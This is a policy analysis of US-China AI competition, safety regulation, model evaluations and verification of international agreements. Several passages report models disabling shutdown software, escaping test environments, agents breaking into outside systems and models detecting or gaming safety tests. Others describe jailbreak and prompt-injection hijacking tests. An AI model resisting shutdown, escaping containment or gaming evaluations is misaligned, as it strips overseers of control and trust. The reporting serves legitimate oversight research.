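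That limit may leave the US a good deal of room to be careful. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having nine times as much compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. Parrack reasons that as models do more of the research, more compute means more researchers and experiments, so the US could slow down and still speed up again later. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety advocates propose would affect the race by only 1–2%.

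National totals can overstate America's advantage, though, because its chips are spread among many companies. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the United States has five times as much compute as China. But China puts two thirds of its chips into one national project, and its best models are only three to six months behind. The group would prefer that both countries stop racing, but it considers enforcing the chip controls the most important step for anyone who wants America to win.

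### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off regulation until it has won the AI race. Delaying regulation is worthwhile only if the lead lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and getting ahead brings more security than hurried development takes away.

Abiri thinks all three conditions fail. Rivals catch up within months. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability, and environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Weaker oversight would leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to AI-assisted biological weapons later, and eventually to systems that nobody can control. If each country drops its rules because the other might, both end up less safe.

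Abiri also sees a milder version of the pattern in Beijing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and strict content controls.

The evidence that leads vanish is weaker than Abiri suggests. One figure rests on Arena's votes, which partly reflect style. Abiri also cites MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but the gap may have shrunk only because the test had become too easy. The comparison with cars is also loose, because emissions rules created customers for electric cars, while safety tests may not do the same for AI models.

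Abiri accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if a year's lead brought a decisive advantage, such as secure infrastructure or a military breakthrough. Anthropic expects something close to that, because it thinks models will soon do much of the work of building their successors.

American rules also cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model. This weakens the case for the United States to regulate alone, but it doesn't support deregulation, because less testing by American companies would not make Chinese models safer.

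### China in American debates on regulation

American politicians and companies regularly use China as an argument against regulation, and Abiri documents many examples. When President Trump took office in 2025, he revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety, describing its requirements as a threat to American leadership. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which its supporters said the country needed to beat China, but the ban never became law. OpenAI told the government that state rules could harm national security, and Google asked for federal law to override them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race, and notes that some won large defence contracts in the same years.

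David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", has made the argument most bluntly. In June 2026 he opposed an agency that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, saying the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). When Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of front-end coding ability on 17 July, he blamed American bans on new data centres and proposals for government approval of models, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race" (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block models that failed independent safety tests.

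Sacks is right that a slow approval process could use up part of a short lead. A one-month delay is 11–17% of a six-to-nine-month lead. But a company can train its next model while officials test the current one, so delaying a release doesn't necessarily delay research by as much.

Regulation also does not explain Kimi K3's success. Under the executive order Trump signed in June, companies voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release. The main exception was the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, but the company's models were available again two weeks before K3 came out. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus writes that China is closing the gap, but not because America has too much regulation.

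Officials still face a hard choice. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), stricter rules could slow American companies while China speeds up, and looser ones raise the risk that a company will release something dangerous. Trump has so far chosen speed. Kumari reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Anthropic's promise to pause

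In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy linking its models' abilities to required safeguards. It promised to pause development and release if a model's abilities reached a dangerous level before the safeguards for that level were ready. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and omits that promise.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases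 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that they are safe, but the tests don't prove that they are dangerous either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
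- Washington had come to favour competitiveness and economic growth over safety.
- No company can build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND has concluded that protecting a model from the most capable governments' hackers is "currently not possible".

The racing model helps to show when a lone pause would backfire. In the earlier example, one team's full precautions lowered the risk of disaster from 50% to 44%. But if the rival takes almost no precautions (*s* = 0.1), the other team's move from *s* = 0.5 to complete safety raises the risk from 83% to 90%, because the careless team now wins nearly every time. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest if its competitors are reckless. However, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have adopted similar policies, though these may be weaker in practice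 than on paper.

Williams and Freund also point out that a footnote to the old promise let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level without equivalent ones. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its decision as an excuse. On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could have forced a pause.

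Instead of the promise, Anthropic publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It kept its existing safeguards. By the end of May 2026 it had revised the policy three more times, according to its own list of versions.

### Testing and security

Rivalry has also led governments to fund some safety work. The American and British institutes have tested a series of Chinese models because their governments want to know how close China is and how much time defenders have to prepare. But these tests mostly measure what a model can do. They don't make its developer more careful, and they can add to the fear of falling behind. After AISI published its July estimate of the gap, an Indian technology executive told NDTV that "soon there won't be a gap at all". In the racing model, knowing that a rival is close makes a hostile leader cut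 precautions.

Fear of theft gives companies a reason to spend on security. Anthropic has committed to what it calls "moonshot" projects to protect its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical work on its models and have AI search the logs for threats, including from its own staff and the models. These measures protect the American lead and make it harder to steal a model, remove its safeguards and misuse it. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder.

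Competition between companies can raise standards too. Within months of Anthropic publishing its first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to use.

### Is China racing for the same goal?

In the racing model, there is one finish line and only the winner gets a prize. Anthropic rejected this picture in May, writing that the word "race" falsely suggests that one side will eventually win for good. It said the two countries are competing over how widely they use AI as well as how capable it is.

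Chinese leaders have described their goal in both ways. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. But the government's AI+ policy is mostly about using AI in the economy. In July 2026 Xi said in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's "solo performance", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He was promoting a new international organisation China had set up, so the speech is weak evidence of what Beijing would do with a lead. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are also trying to reach the frontier, whatever the government's priorities.

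The difference matters because, in the model, the leader's caution depends on how much the second team minds losing. If Beijing cares more about using AI in factories than about building the most powerful system first, it has less reason to take risks to overtake, and American developers can be more careful without losing their lead. If Washington wrongly believes that Beijing is racing for a decisive prize, it will give up safety unnecessarily.

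### The nearest competitor

The leading American companies are closer to one another than to China. On the Artificial Analysis index in July, only one point separated Anthropic's best public model from OpenAI's, and Kimi K3 was behind both. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto says he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and others will find it hard to catch up. In the racing model, the important gap is between the leader and the second team, and export controls on China don't widen the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

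In his September essay, Amodei also blames "commercial incentives" for the risk of a race to the bottom. American companies compete for the same customers, and a company that spends an extra three months on testing may lose them to an American rival long before a Chinese one catches up.

The rivalry with China also limits how far American companies could slow down if they agreed to do so together, and it gives politicians a reason to reject rules that would force them to slow down. Competition at home therefore probably explains more of the developers' haste, while the rivalry explains more of the government's reluctance to regulate.

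Anthropic's current policy shows why a national lead might not give developers more time to make their models safe. The company promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one like it. A two-year lead over every Chinese company would not commit Anthropic to a delay if OpenAI were two months behind.

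## How do safety rules and safeguards compare in the two countries?

China has stricter binding rules on AI services for the public, but they mainly control content. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI safety and relies on voluntary testing, company policies and a few state laws. Leading American developers publish more than Chinese ones about whether their models could help cause severe harm. Sanctions probably weaken Chinese safeguards somewhat by encouraging companies to release their models' weights. There is much less evidence that the chip shortage has reduced safety testing.

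### China's checks before launch

China's main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, a company must pass a government security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators before it launches a public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Research and internal tools are exempt. A total of 346 services had filed by April 2025, according to *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears, 2026). Baidu launched its Ernie Bot chatbot 16 days after the rules took effect, so the process can be quick for a company that has prepared.

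China also has binding rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic images and video, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Since September 2025, providers have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a second label in the file's data.

A companion standard lists 31 risks and focuses on "content security", which includes censorship, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. Under the standard, developers should filter their training data and monitor users' requests and the model's answers. They run the tests themselves or choose a company to do so. The standard isn't legally binding, but the authorities run their own tests before launch, so developers can't approve their own products.

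China deals with severe risks mostly through guidance. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, a national standards committee under the internet regulator, covers models that acquire permissions without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. According to the preface, AI could improve itself faster than people can foresee or control.

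China's framework imposes no binding duties based on a model's capability, according to a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in The Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Developers must satisfy regulators about their chatbots' answers, but no binding rule requires them to find out whether the underlying model could run a cyberattack.

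That may change for agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China is also drafting a compulsory safety standard for agents, which the head of the research group Concordia AI says would be the world's first, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

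### Voluntary federal tests and compulsory state reports

No American federal law requires a developer to test a model before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, and it rules out compulsory licensing.

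*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government planned to show the framework's details only to companies that might take part. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, released a coalition letter asking President Trump to publish them. While the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell what the tests cover or whether a model has done badly.

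Officials can still apply pressure. Besides issuing the June order that took Anthropic's models off the market, they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners from 26 June. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July after more testing.

In May 2026 CAISI, the federal testing centre, also added or renewed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do. In September the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that includes safety checks by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*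 (2026).

California has gone further with SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. California doesn't test or approve models, but it can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including when a company breaks its own plan.

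Thresholds like these miss some strong Chinese models. By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the compute threshold. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI. Chinese developers adopted efficient designs partly because they were short of chips, and those designs also help keep their models below thresholds based on training compute.

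Other states have found it harder to act. A Utah bill with similar thresholds died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would originally have barred states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic co-author is reworking it to override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump prefers "self-policing" by the industry and could veto what they pass.

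| Measure | Binding? | What it requires before or at release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 generative AI rules | Yes, for public services | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Developer, then government |
| China's Framework 3.0 | No | Nothing compulsory | No enforcement |
| US executive order | No | Up to 30 days of government access | Federal agencies |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for the largest developers | Published risk plan and model report | Developer; the state can sue |
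| American companies' own policies | No, unless a state law enforces them | Safeguards that the company has chosen | Company and evaluators it invites |

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 under test

CAISI's July assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tested the model's cyber safeguards in two ways. In one test, CAISI sent 30 clearly malicious requests, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get round safeguards). In the other, GLM-5.2 worked as an agent on 10 ExploitBench tasks, building attacks on known browser flaws, and never refused. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with hacking when nothing in the request is openly malicious.

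Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none out of ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). All ten came from one benchmark built around one browser engine. Defenders also do this kind of work, so refusing it also hinders them. When escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more restricted American models were less useful, according to The Standard.

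GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI does not say how many questions it asked. It graded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check accuracy, so some of the detailed answers may have been wrong.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. CAISI hid instructions for four malicious goals in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks on each model. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system then developed new attacks for each model in five separate runs, using one goal and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones.

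CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with separate filters that screen for dangerous requests. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without adding filters, as someone hosting them privately might. Z.ai's own online service may therefore refuse more requests than GLM-5.2 did in the test. But CAISI didn't try to remove the safeguards trained into the weights, so a determined user could probably get more help than the testers did.

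The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 found that its safeguards never stopped it from attempting the offensive cyber work in the tests, which consisted of 41 ExploitBench tasks and ten attempts to attack a simulated company network. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. They switched off the American models' outer filters to measure those models' full ability, so the assessment can't show whether the public versions would have refused.

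Both testers are government bodies, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on China. Advocates of tougher measures use its findings. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" based on CAISI's reports, and urges Washington to take "direct action to degrade China's AI developers". Outsiders can repeat ExploitBench, which is public, but not CAISI's biology and malicious-request tests, because it keeps those questions private. CAISI also published results that favour GLM-5.2, such as those on hijacking, which is some evidence that it isn't simply building a case against Chinese models.

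A Beijing group, Fangcun AI, also found weaknesses in DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash when it ran 34 evaluations of the model in October, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When warned that a shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 models in several tests.

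Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models.

### What companies publish

SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine of the 31 had results available by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. American developers have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but SemiAnalysis gave no comparable percentage for them.

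The 3.6% partly reflects how SemiAnalysis counted. It included 116 research models and did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). A company that tested only its flagship and released ten smaller versions would score one in eleven. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety, because companies name their versions and sizes differently. It also noted that a missing result doesn't prove there was no test.

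Chinese companies have made promises similar to those of American companies. In December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 others signed voluntary Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that every Chinese frontier company has worse safety and transparency practices than even Elon Musk's xAI. It suggests that a binding Chinese law at least as strong as SB 53 would make Beijing's appeals for cooperation more credible.

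Official policy is one reason Chinese companies say little in public about AI incidents. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that they must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. Z.ai used to keep a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but it took the list down and now says it will publish such findings through state databases. US federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported break-ins by their own agents. The Chinese technical papers that Colville reviewed describe agents misusing network access and crashing internal systems, but none describes an attack on another organisation.

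The known break-ins at outside companies involved American models, so greater disclosure in the US doesn't mean that its models are under better control. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has also got round the limits of a test environment at UK AISI, according to researchers quoted in The Standard.

Observers disagree about how seriously Chinese developers take severe risks. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two specialists' impressions of a Shanghai conference in July. Graylin heard that developers treat safety as a matter of obeying government rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Triolo saw a maturing field. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests, and a Beijing institute has built a benchmark that includes catastrophic risks. Both men were reporting conversations and presentations,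 which are weaker evidence than measures of research or spending.

Triolo also found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to companies' unreleased models. The laboratory develops its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. China's equivalent of the American and British institutes mainly represents the country abroad, and in 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

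### Does scarce compute squeeze safety testing?

Several Chinese contacts told Graylin that a laboratory short of compute is more likely to cut corners on safety, and that Washington would therefore sell more chips if it cared about safety. The link is plausible, but nobody has shown it. No Chinese developer has published how much compute it spends on safety work, and the people making the argument want the export controls eased.

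Running the tests takes little compute. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens in each of ten attempts, or 1 billion in total. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on a single platform in one October week, according to Geo News. K3 is a larger model that needs roughly eight times as much arithmetic per token, so its test took at most about 0.02% as much computation as that week's traffic. Fangcun ran its 34 evaluations without funding or free computing from DeepSeek, and publishing a result the company already has takes no compute.

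A shortage of chips could hinder the training of safer models more than their testing, because training takes far more compute. According to Graylin, the shortage also takes up engineering time, because Chinese developers have to adapt their models to domestic chips. Some of that time might otherwise go to safety. American developers have much more compute, yet their agents still broke out of their test environments, so extra chips would not necessarily have made Chinese developers more careful.

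### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can alter them to remove its refusals. CAISI says safeguards on open-weight models can be circumvented however well they resist jailbreaks. China's TC260 also notes that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy. UK AISI sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in open models with growing cyber abilities, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Jack Clark says most AI safety policy assumes that a few companies control access to the strongest models, and thinks releasing a model like Kimi K3 undoes that assumption.

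Moonshot released K3's weights after the British and American institutes published their finding about its safeguards, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. No rule in either country required the company to fix the problem first.

The link between sanctions and open release is less certain, because companies also had commercial reasons to release model weights. Sanctions probably led companies to release some of the models whose safeguards users can remove, but nobody has measured how many.

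Openness also helps outside testers, since CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it without Z.ai's permission. Beijing may now restrict this openness. In July China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to Hogue-Spears. Tighter limits would keep more safeguards in place but make it harder for foreigners to test the models independently.

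### Testing from a distance

CAISI can examine an American model before release, with the developer's help and the model's safeguards switched off. It has no such agreements with Chinese developers, so it can usually examine their models only after release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests may miss. Developers' cooperation would make these differences easier to find, but the committee mainly recommends building American alternatives, tracking where Chinese models are used and working with allies.

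Sanctions are only one possible cause of this distance. Even without chip controls, the two governments would have reasons to keep their strongest models from each other, and no study has measured how much joint safety research the controls have prevented. However, China's standards committee TC260 lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk in their own right, because they can cut off chips, software and tools.

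Even without cooperation between the two countries, Chinese regulators can use what American companies disclose to write their own guidance. The misbehaviour that TC260 describes in its framework, including escapes from test environments, closely matches incidents that American companies had made public. Chinese companies publish much less for American testers to learn from.

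## Can the two countries agree on limits while sanctioning each other?

The United States and China have agreed on a few things while sanctioning each other, but not on any limit to how powerful a model either side may build. Such a limit would need inspections, and inspectors would mostly have to count chips, including those that smugglers have hidden from American officials.

### The talks so far

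In November 2023 both governments signed a declaration on AI risks at the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States refused. Scientists have proposed more specific limits. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, issued a non-binding statement proposing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

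Officials from the two countries first met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The White House and the State Department ran the American side and treated the talks as a way to manage security risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks. No second round followed. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

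The talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session in New York in September, during a round of trade talks. Bessent had told Axios he expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models.

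Days later Xi visited Washington, and the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold the next exchange by November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The channel still lacks basic rules. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an incident (a stolen model, an intrusion, a market crash) and who would answer at each end. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents from one country accidentally entering the other's infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not an attack.

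Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. (The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) China's account says only that AI should stay under human control, without mentioning military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Washington has not explained whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has said how it would check the other's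 compliance, and an outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or just accepted it.

The next AI dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News, but relations had worsened by then. Beijing called the rule on rented chips "economic coercion", according to *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Beijing also complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, a rare use of financial sanctions in AI. On 30 November China announced export controls on some advanced robots, and Washington warned American companies about the risks of doing business there.

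The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a collapse of the trade truce could end the dialogue too. The two governments have so far kept the disputes separate. China extended its pause on mineral restrictions eight days after Washington published the chip rule.

### Three American proposals

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It argues that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement does not mention China, but tools that slowed only American developers would not pace the whole frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*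 (Gold, 2026).

The signatories disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who worried about excessive regulation and a Google employee who thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. The newsletter writer thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

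In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan places no duties on Chinese developers, but Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far American companies can slow down. If the 60-to-90-day wait delayed all of a company's progress, it would use up a quarter to three quarters of a lead of four to eight months.

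On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which depends on how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

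The proposal would need Chinese developers to take part, since their best models are only months behind American ones. Anyone with enough chips can measure the perplexity of an open-weight Chinese model after its release. But a limit would have to stop unreleased models in either country, and nobody outside the company can reliably measure their perplexity.

### What Beijing wants

In mid-September China's foreign ministry rejected American developers' calls for a slowdown and warned against "spreading panic", according to the Axios report. A week later Xi told Trump at the White House that AI must develop under human control. The two positions are compatible because Beijing accepts rules about control but has not accepted a limit on the pace of development. Such a limit would probably preserve the American lead if both sides slowed equally.

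Beijing also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, though it is willing to keep talking to Washington, according to a foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has more partners at the UN than it would in a two-country deal. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at its Shanghai conference in July, according to Asia Times.

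Chinese experts disagree about how much the talks can achieve. A Fudan University centre wrote that the May summit had made the handling of AI more pragmatic (*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, later described distrust spreading into AI security after Kimi K3's release, when Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. They expected more restrictions whatever the talks produced.

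Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI, though he said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted reasonable safety rules, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks, but called an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

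### Checking an agreement through chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which are easier to count than ideas or data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how two hostile governments could check each other's compliance. It first covers how to find the chips, then possible ways to show that they are not training a forbidden model.

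If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in each declared data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because many small sites can train one model together and may be hard to spot.

A chip could also report its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes *t* seconds puts an upper limit on the distance:

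distance ≤ speed of light × t / 2

Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so a signal takes at least 17 milliseconds to make the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply sooner, the chip is not in Shenzhen. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another machine.

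Inspectors would next have to check what the chips do. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take at least 28 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours a month, so its operator would have to account for at least 61% of them to show that it had not done such a run that month. A model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes only about a tenth as much computation, and ruling out a run of that size would mean accounting for 96%. As training becomes more efficient, inspectors can therefore allow less unexplained chip time.

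Inspectors could check the operator's records by repeating a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart call building one "a tall order". They could also look for patterns in power use and network traffic. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the operators cooperated, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

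Limiting the connections between groups of chips looks more promising. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside and very slow ones outside, which could serve users but not take part efficiently in a large training run. DeepSeek's 64-chip groups of Ascend 950DTs, for example, generate about 435,000 tokens a second, which is less than 2 megabytes of text. During training, chips must repeatedly exchange updates to the model's parameters. At one byte per parameter, a single full update for V4-Pro would take about ten days to send at that speed. A link 100 times as fast, to leave room for users' long prompts, would still take two and a half hours per update, and training requires many thousands of updates. Better ways of compressing the updates would make this limit less effective.

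| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | How many chips a declared site has | Usable now, with access |
| Power records and infrared images | Whether a large site exists | Usable now, but can't identify AI training alone |
| Limits on outside connections | That a group of chips can't join a large training run | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processor fitted beside each chip | That the chip is doing the declared work | One version could take under two years to design and test |
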